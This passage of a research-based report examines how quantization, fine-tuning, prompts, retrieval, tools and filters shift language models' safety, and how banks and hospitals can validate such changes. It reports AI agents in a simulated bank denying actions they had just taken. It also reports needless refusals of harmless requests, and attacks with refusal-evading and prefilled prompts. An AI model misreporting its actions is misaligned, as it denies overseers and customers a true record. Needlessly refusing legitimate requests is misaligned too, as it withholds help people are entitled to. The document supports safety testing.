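The 4-bit results vary much more. In Twagirayezu and Mitra's experiment, 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, while its accuracy on the medical exam fell by less than a point. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often after 4-bit quantization. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small models and estimated, after calibrating against human judgements, that harmful compliance rose by an average of 2.6 points at 4 bits. Four of the eight models refused significantly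 less often, and none refused significantly more often.

Refusal rates don't show whether a model makes emergency referrals when they are needed, which is the behaviour the hospital needs most. Twagirayezu and Mitra also ran part of HealthBench. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's overall score fell only from 23.6% to 22.9%, but its score on conversations that called for an emergency referral fell from 28.9% to 21.2%. There were only 19 of those conversations and the model graded its own answers, so this result is little more than a reason to run a larger test.

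The quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. Kadadekar examined 11 model versions quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of the model's ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. A team that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all seven. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model.

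A test of refusals can also miss other damage. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusals stayed intact as precision fell, while bias in open-ended answers worsened. Its explanation is that alignment training gives a model a wide margin on openly harmful requests, so small errors in the weights seldom change the decision. Kadadekar's results show that this margin is not always wide enough. For the bank, a change in how the assistant describes or advises different groups of customers could be as serious as a failure to refuse a harmful request.

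### Why the studies disagree

Kaya investigated whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect as quantization, starting by comparing three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of harmful requests written to get around refusals, compared with 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. In a different test, where the reply already began in a compliant way, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

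Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These pushed the models' behaviour in different directions, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the effect, and scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Both the pattern and the size of the errors therefore matter. Two methods that store weights at 4 bits produce different patterns, which would explain why the standard 4-bit format shifted Llama and Qwen in Kaya's tests but Q4_K_M shifted neither.

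This also helps reconcile Kaya's results with Kadadekar's. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell by more than 20 points in AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B, but the two studies used different requests and different quantized files. A bank can therefore learn little about the file it will run from a report that "4-bit Llama" is safe or unsafe.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter one in the hypothetical chain. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. This is encouraging, but the model in the chain would still need to be tested.

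The software that runs a model can also quantize its cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache and 65.0% with a 4-bit one. It refused 76.6% at 3 bits, but only 34.7% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen at 3 bits, from 51.9% to 32.8%. The cache setting doesn't change the weights, so a fingerprint of the weight file would not reveal the change.

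### Quantization combined with fine-tuning

Some methods quantize and train at once. QLoRA stores the original weights at low precision and trains a LoRA adapter with them, which lets a small organisation fine-tune a large model cheaply. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with QLoRA and two other methods that involve training, using ordinary chat data. Before this, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table gives the rates afterwards, with results for their own repair method in the last column.

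| Precision | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 bits | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 bits | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 made little difference with any of these methods. That suggests the training caused most of the damage at those precisions, consistent with the earlier evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals. Below 4 bits, the loss of precision clearly added to the damage. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports a similar pattern in the wider literature, where methods that train during quantization tend to weaken safety, while results for rounding alone are mixed.

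Q-resafe repairs a quantized model by using the original as a guide. It works in three steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts, and label the original's answer as the better of each pair.
2. Estimate how much each weight affects the answers, and select the most important ones (60% of them in the main experiments).
3. Train changes to those weights alone, so that the better answers become more likely, and store the changes at low precision.

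A version that needs no training keeps the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. In the sampling test above, the 4-bit Llama 2 had a compliance rate of 30.6% with this method, compared with 37.1% with plain AWQ and 29.8% for the original model.

The hospital worked in a different order, quantizing a model that the vendor had already fine-tuned. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. For each layer of the original aligned model, the researchers fit a simple classifier that separates the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. They choose quantization settings that keep the fine-tuned model's harmless activations close to their current values and move the harmful ones back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca data, the share of harmful responses was 3.1% without the method and 0.8% with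 it. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the rates were 40.4% and 7.9%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than a percentage point in both cases.

The main experiments with Q-realign used 8-bit quantization, so they don't show how well it would protect the hospital's 4-bit copy. Wee and colleagues report a method that preserves safety at 4 bits across several model families. It needs only standard calibration data, which would suit a deployer without a collection of harmful requests.

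### System prompts

With the weights fixed, the system prompt alone can change how a model handles a dangerous question. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four closed models on 300 clinical questions each, many with important details missing. One prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it did not. An answer counted as unsafe if it was overconfident, for example by recommending treatment without asking for a missing test result.

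The second prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. The share of answers that included a request for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. Scores from a second language model on the same answers also showed an improvement in safety, but of 13.1 points, about half as much.

Afrasyab also tested whether the headings in the structured prompt were what lowered the rate. On a smaller set of questions, the rate was 46.7% with the simple prompt and 22.9% with the structured one. Keeping the same headings but telling the model to commit to a definite answer raised the rate to 79.8%. That version also produced the shortest answers of the structured prompts. A hospital that rewrites its prompt because the replies are too long or too hesitant could therefore unintentionally make the replies more dangerous.

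However, by encouraging caution, the structured prompt also reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases that did contain enough information. GPT-5.5's rate barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58 percentage points.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports the opposite adjustment. With the first prompt, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 responded to 32.7% of test questions with advice to see a doctor, which is little help to a nurse who has to treat the patient. A new prompt reduced that to 3.2% and raised the share of key facts in the answers from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. The developers accepted this increase, which may well have been the right choice for trained staff, but using the same prompt in an assistant for patients would need a separate decision.

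These trade-offs seem to be typical. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different prompts. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused, and had much less effect on how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A validator who sees refusals rise after a prompt change should therefore check whether the model has also begun to refuse legitimate customers' requests.

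### Retrieved documents

Retrieval can make a model's answers more accurate. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, changing the material supplied with each question but not the weights. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm or delay if someone acted on them. The last column of the table counts the risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked repeatedly.

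| Material supplied | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's summary of the evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same summary plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Documents from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote their summaries, so no real search will match the results in the second row. Ordinary retrieval still reduced high-risk errors by about a fifth. The multi-step search was more accurate than the single search but produced more high-risk errors, so a hospital that chose between them on accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one.

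Retrieval can also weaken refusals, even when the documents are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% without the paragraphs to 9.2% with them, and was still 7.9% when all five were safe. In one example, a model used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. The models also added harmful details from their training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

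An and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to refuse a request to summarise sources because it looks unlike the requests in their safety training. The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 1% with safe documents, and Gemma-7B appeared to become safer. But Gemma also refused 22.2% of harmless questions when given documents, so its apparent safety came partly from being bad at the task. The bank therefore can't ensure that the assistant's answers are safe just by approving every document in the collection.

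### Tools

Tools let a model act as well as write, for example by looking up an account or booking an appointment. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that read both images and text, with and without tools. On every test set, every model in the main experiment failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests when it had tools. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

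The instructions that come with tools may explain part of this. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B becomes less safe when its input includes a description of its role as an agent, directions for using tools and the tools' specifications. The separation between harmful and harmless requests along the model's refusal direction also weakens, much as it does after fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning, adding this text doesn't change the weights, and removing it restores the original input.

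Neither experiment used banking or hospital tools, so their figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be there. The arrangement of tools and models can also make a system safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who ran an automated search for safer ways to combine several model agents and improved the safety score by 79.4%.

### Filters

A filter, often a small language model, can protect users even when fine-tuning has weakened the main model. This could matter a great deal in medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. UltraMedical, which did better than its general-purpose base in the simulated hospital room, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, compared with 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

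The four filters that Li and colleagues tested prevented some unsafe answers, but they blocked requests crudely and offered little safe help instead. For example, a patient who asks how many tablets are dangerous may already have overdosed. Blocking the reply withholds dangerous details, but the patient still needs to know where to get urgent care.

General-purpose filters may not recognise the risks specific to an industry. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists content risks for financial firms and tests open-source filters on examples collected by having people probe for failures. The filters missed most of the risks. A bank that adds such a filter still has to test it on the kind of conversations its own system will handle.

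A filter also works only where someone has installed it. Meta, for example, publishes its Llama Guard filters as separate models, so downloading Llama does not install one. Suppose a developer's model gives harmful replies to 10% of risky messages, and its filter blocks four out of five of those replies. The developer then reports a rate of 2%. If a hospital downloads the weights without the filter, the rate for its patients is 10%.

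## How can a validator tell that safety has got worse?

The usual way to measure a change in safety behaviour is to run the same test on a model before and after the modification and compare the rates of harmful answers. This comparison can easily mislead, because scores vary between runs and serious failures may be too rare for a few hundred prompts to reveal. The language models that usually score the answers also make mistakes, and most standard tests measure only refusals.

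### How much scores vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues wanted to reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to safety, but first had to find out whether their measurements were repeatable. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They loaded the models at 4 bits, trained LoRA adapters for five passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. They repeated every run with five random seeds. Including some Llama models trained on Llama's own answers, they had 150 fine-tuned versions.

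Their test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from threats to unqualified financial advice. A separate language model judged whether each response fulfilled the request. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

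| What the researchers changed | Effect on the share of unsafe requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Nothing (five tests of the same model at temperature 0.7) | Scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
| Random seed in training | Up to 9 percentage points between two versions |
| Temperature, from 0 to 0.7 | Higher on average for Llama, no clear effect for Mistral |
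| Passes through the data, from one to five | Rose further or stayed at the raised level |
| Training answers, from those in the datasets to Llama's own | Much less damage to safety |

Fine-tuning on the answers in Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially less safe in every case, so a single test would have detected the change. Deciding which of two fine-tuned versions was safer would have taken more than one test if their scores were a few points apart. For example, one fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another, so a validator who ran the test once would have recorded only one of these answers.

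Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating tests and covering every generation setting that users can change. If the hospital's assistant runs at a temperature of 0.7, a test at 0 could miss some of its harmful answers.

With GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, the researchers instead found that fine-tuned versions were safer on average than the original, probably because OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning. OpenAI also flagged their account because of test questions about political campaigning, and they had to drop ten prompts. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use any prompt the test requires.

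### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 300 independent messages that each mention a danger sign, and it handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When a test finds no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of messages. If 2,000 such messages arrived each month, a failure rate of 1% would mean 20 dangerous drafts a month.

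The messages have to be independent for this to work. Sending thirty messages ten times each gives a better estimate of how the assistant handles those thirty, but it doesn't test 300 different situations.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts. If the rate of harmful answers is p₁ before a change and p₂ after it, the number needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

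The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives a sample size of about 765 prompts per version.

| Rate of harmful answers before → after | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | about 2,320 |
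| 1% → 3% | about 765 |
| 1% → 5% | about 280 |
| 1% → 10% | about 100 |

With the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, a validator would have only about a 57% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

The figures above assume that each version answers its own set of prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, so one version may simply get a harder set. Using the same prompts for both removes this source of chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, express the benefit as

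Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old).

Var measures how much scores vary from prompt to prompt, and Cov measures how much the two versions' scores rise and fall together. If both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, Cov is positive and the difference between their scores is easier to measure.

Suppose the old version fails on 8 of 765 messages, the new one fails on 23, and both fail on six of the same messages. The modification has caused 17 new failures and repaired two. McNemar's test, which *BRIDGE (2026)* lists as the method for comparing two trained models on the same cases, uses only the 19 messages where the results differ. If new failures and repairs were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur about 0.07% of the time. Treating the results as two separate samples raises this probability to about 0.65%, which is weaker evidence of a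 change.

Pairing also reduces the number of messages needed. If 2.5% of messages produced new failures and 0.5% produced repairs, about 590 messages would be enough to detect the rise from 1% to 3%. The validator can then read the 17 messages that the old version handled properly and the new one did not, and look for what they have in common.

### Showing that any loss is small

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If the old version fails on one of 100 test messages and the new version fails on three, the difference is far from significant. But the true failure rate could still have risen by about five percentage points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

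A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is acceptable. The validator decides in advance on the largest tolerable rise in harm, called the margin, and approves the new version only if the data rule out anything larger. Let d be the measured rise in harmful answers, s its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and m the margin. The two approaches are then:

- **No detected harm:** approve if d − 1.645s ≤ m.
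- **Non-inferiority:** approve if d + 1.645s ≤ m.

A noisier test has a larger standard error, s, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's quality score has fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and s is 0.10. The model would pass the first rule about 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

Another simulation used a model with 32 categories of use, one of which had got slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. With 512 examples in each category, a no-detected-harm rule approved the model in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test approved it in 2.6%. A loss so close to the limit would have been hard to detect with any test. The results differed because the no-detected-harm rule approves a model when the evidence is unclear, and the non-inferiority test does not.

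Their non-inferiority test requires every category to pass, so a bank could use it to stop better answers about fees from hiding worse ones about financial difficulty. However, the test needs a lot of data. If both versions truly fail 1% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, each version needs its own set of about 1,220 prompts for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of handwritten digits, it never had enough data to approve an update and kept the old model every time. A hospital that has stored its old weights can also keep its old model when it has too little data to approve an update.

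With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored 60,112 evaluations and found that two ways of wrapping a model each lowered average safety by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were significant but within the two-point margin the researcher had set in advance.

Small losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. *BRIDGE* calls this risk "bio-creep", a term from work on approving medical devices. If each update may raise the rate of harmful answers by up to one point, ten approved updates could raise it by up to ten. The validator should therefore also compare each new version with the first one the institution approved.

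### When the judge makes mistakes

Researchers describe a judge's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of harm is r, then on average

reported rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 1% of answers are harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. The measured rate of harm is therefore about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If the true rate is above about 17%, the same judge's measured rate is too low.

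The mistakes also make it harder to detect a change. If the true rate rose from 1% to 3%, the reported rate would rise from 2.9% to 4.6%. Detecting that rise would take about 1,830 prompts for each version, instead of the 765 needed without the mistakes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the reported rate by turning the formula around:

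estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula turns 2.88% back into 1%, provided that the validator knows how accurate the judge is. To estimate that accuracy, people have to label a sample of answers, and small errors in the estimate matter a great deal when harm is rare. If the validator estimated the specificity at 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals. They also recommend labelling more of the kind of answer that adds most to the uncertainty, which means safe answers when harm is rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* applies the same formula to judges that choose the better of two answers. A bank may find it simpler to have staff check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

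The test's format and scoring method can also affect the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on some benchmarks. Searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, instead of using a language model as the judge, would have changed the conclusions of four of five exploratory analyses. A validator should therefore use the same format and scoring method for both versions.

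### What refusal tests miss

Refusal tests don't measure the harm an answer can do by leaving something out. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios and scored harm from what each answer left out separately from harm in what it said. In one scenario, a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years has ten days of tablets left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of this and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but refused all five times to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the same request appeared to come from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule every time.

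A schedule has its own risks, and according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. But a refusal test would count the refusal as a success regardless of what the patient would do next.

Scoring can miss omissions even when it is designed to look for them. Gringras had one language model score answers with a detailed checklist and another score them with simpler criteria. The second model found no harm from omission in 86.6% of the answers where the first had found some. Two physicians who used the simpler criteria agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests the problem lay in the criteria. The checklist scores are not a perfect standard either, because the model that produced them was one of the six under test.

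In finance, an answer can be polite and legal but still wrong for the customer. *One Size Fits None (2026)* reports that models base investment advice largely on how much risk customers say they will accept, but suitability rules also require advisers to consider how much customers can afford to lose. A retired customer who likes risk but needs the money for care fees next year could get dangerous advice without asking for anything that a model should refuse. *ShiJianBench (2026)*, a benchmark for investment advisers, includes a pass-or-fail check for promises of guaranteed returns and pressure to take unsuitable risks.

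Validators need to test for needless refusals separately, because they can't infer the rate of these refusals from the rate of violations. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one with similar wording. Across 72 models, the rate of needless refusals was unrelated to the rate of violations.

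### A medical benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in ten specialties, built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It lists 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. The main score gives more weight to errors that could do more damage. A language model matches each answer to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

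Among 20 leading models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst of these systems was safer.

Of the 1,100 tasks, 1,000 are variations on 100 basic cases, so the tasks are not independent. Every model did worse on the variations, though the added details should not have affected the advice. The researchers also keep part of the benchmark private. When they fine-tuned a small MedGemma model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. A hospital should therefore ask what data a vendor trained its model on before relying on the vendor's public test results. It would also need other tests for a patient assistant, since the benchmark's questions come from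 doctors and seldom involve emergencies.

### A financial benchmark

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tests four open-weight models as customer service agents in a simulated bank. The bank's manual paraphrases European rules on matters such as consumer credit, payments and money laundering. The 156 cases cover 11 groups of rules and present each of 39 situations in two wordings and at two levels of pressure on the agent. A program, rather than a language model, scores the messages sent and the log of the agent's actions, counting forbidden actions and needless refusals separately.

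Huyut ran every model in five wrappers, which produced 3,120 conversations. On average, the models handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the wrapper. Many failures involved dates, such as when a customer tried to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit. Having the same model review each action before it took effect cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing needless refusals.

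In 26% of the violations, the agent denied doing what it had just done. For example, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have encouraged these denials, so the exact share is uncertain. But a bank that lets its assistant take actions still needs to check the log.

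An earlier version of the test was too easy to be useful because every wrapper scored at least 97.3%, so Huyut made the cases harder before the main experiment. The final cases are still artificial, and some of the bank's rules are stricter than the law.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

A bank with four adapters, three levels of quantization and five system prompts has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 possible configurations. Testing each one on 765 prompts would produce 45,900 answers to score, before any repeated runs. A validator might instead test the 12 parts separately, changing one at a time and keeping everything else the same.

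Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a model might refuse whenever an internal signal is above 1.0, and a certain request might produce a signal of 1.5. If an adapter and quantization each lower the signal by 0.3, the model still refuses after either change alone, but after both the signal is 0.9 and the model complies.

Huyut's results show how a real combination can fail. The table gives the share of cases that each model handled correctly.

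| Model | Fixed workflow | Tools, full manual | Tools, manual by search | Tools, long customer history | Tools, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Suppose the bank requires 85%. The search wrapper passes with deepseek-v4-flash, and the Qwen model passes with the full manual, but the Qwen model fails with the search wrapper. The Qwen model's drop from the fixed workflow to the search wrapper was statistically significant. The evidence that wrappers affect models differently in general was weaker (p = 0.07).

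Other experiments have found larger differences. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a wrapper that splits each question into smaller tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 models. The reminder changed the rate of needless refusals only modestly in most models, but it raised MedGemma 4B's refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%. MedGemma 4B still violated medical ethics in response to more than 70% of harmful instructions.

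If the bank tests all 60 configurations and picks one that passed, it may pick an unsafe one that passed by luck. If all 60 are unsafe and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 95% of the time. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The bank could instead use one set of prompts to choose a configuration and a fresh set to test it, which would also require only one full validation instead of 60.

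## What do bank supervisors expect when a model changes?

Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee banks, influence when a bank tests a modified assistant and who has to accept the results. In the United States, Britain and Canada, they broadly expect a bank to test a model again after a significant change, have someone independent review it, and take responsibility for models it obtained from others. Canada's guideline will apply these expectations to generative AI from May 2027. Britain's principles are broad enough to include generative AI, but the main US guidance excludes it.

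### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

For 15 years, the main US standard was SR 11-7, a letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve explained that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the bank's assistant, lacks competence if they have never tested a language model, and lacks influence if the product team can ignore them.

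Banks had reason to treat SR 11-7 as binding, even though the agencies called it guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling as the reasons. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible, with a narrower definition of a model and simpler expectations for vendors' products. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance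 on credit scoring models in a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and ties the amount of work to a model's materiality, with more rigorous oversight for more important models. Materiality combines exposure (how much the model's output affects the bank's business) and purpose (what the bank relies on the model to do). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

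Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the timing and extent of revalidation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes, and there is no fixed timetable. If a model's performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and add controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

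Under the passage closest to the hypothetical chain, a bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate its adjustments as part of validation. The hypothetical bank would therefore have to explain why it quantized the model to 4 bits and test the effect, and do the same for its document search and system prompt. It should also understand the vendor's design and development data and keep checking that the model is fit for purpose. This is harder if the vendor refuses to share its code or data, but the bank should still try.

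None of this is enforceable, however, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because both are new and changing quickly. The bank's assistant would fit awkwardly even without this exclusion, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the assistant produces sentences. The agencies leave each bank to set controls for tools outside the guidance through its own risk management practices.

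Other laws still apply to banks' generative AI. FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, lists fair lending law, the rules on explaining a refusal of credit and New York's cybersecurity regulation, among others. It argues that this AI is no less regulated than before, but that banks no longer have a single framework for defending the whole model.

In April, the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC expected it "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Since such a request only gathers views, joint guidance on generative AI probably won't come soon.

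### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's own bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduces a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. Following a presidential executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework therefore covers an ordinary customer service assistant, but the OCC considers it most applicable to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

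Its main principle is that controls may need to be stronger where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says a basic rule-following program that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. If the hypothetical bank gave its assistant a tool for changing repayment plans, the risk would rise even though the weights had not changed.

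Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may do under each of the framework's 16 components. The table applies some of these suggestions to the hypothetical bank.

| Subject | What a bank may do | Example at the hypothetical bank |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes | Document again what the system is for, which data and tools it can use and when a person must step in; reassess its risk | Do this after adding the repayment tool |
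| Provenance | Link the model's origin to its entry in the bank's inventory and consider it when rating risk | Record the developer's release, the vendor's fine-tuned version and the bank's 4-bit copy |
| Accountable owners | Name the accountable executives and an owner for each use | Name an owner for the assistant as well as an executive for AI in general |
| Third-party models | Adapt the scope and frequency of validation to the bank's reliance on outside or continuously updated models | Test each new version from the vendor |
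| Monitoring | Track average performance and rare events that could cause material harm | Look for missed mentions of suicide as well as the average quality of replies |

Provenance is especially useful for open-weight models because an inventory entry that gives only the original model's name would not show that a vendor had fine-tuned it or that the bank had quantized it. The OCC also groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under assurance, meaning evidence that controls continue to work.

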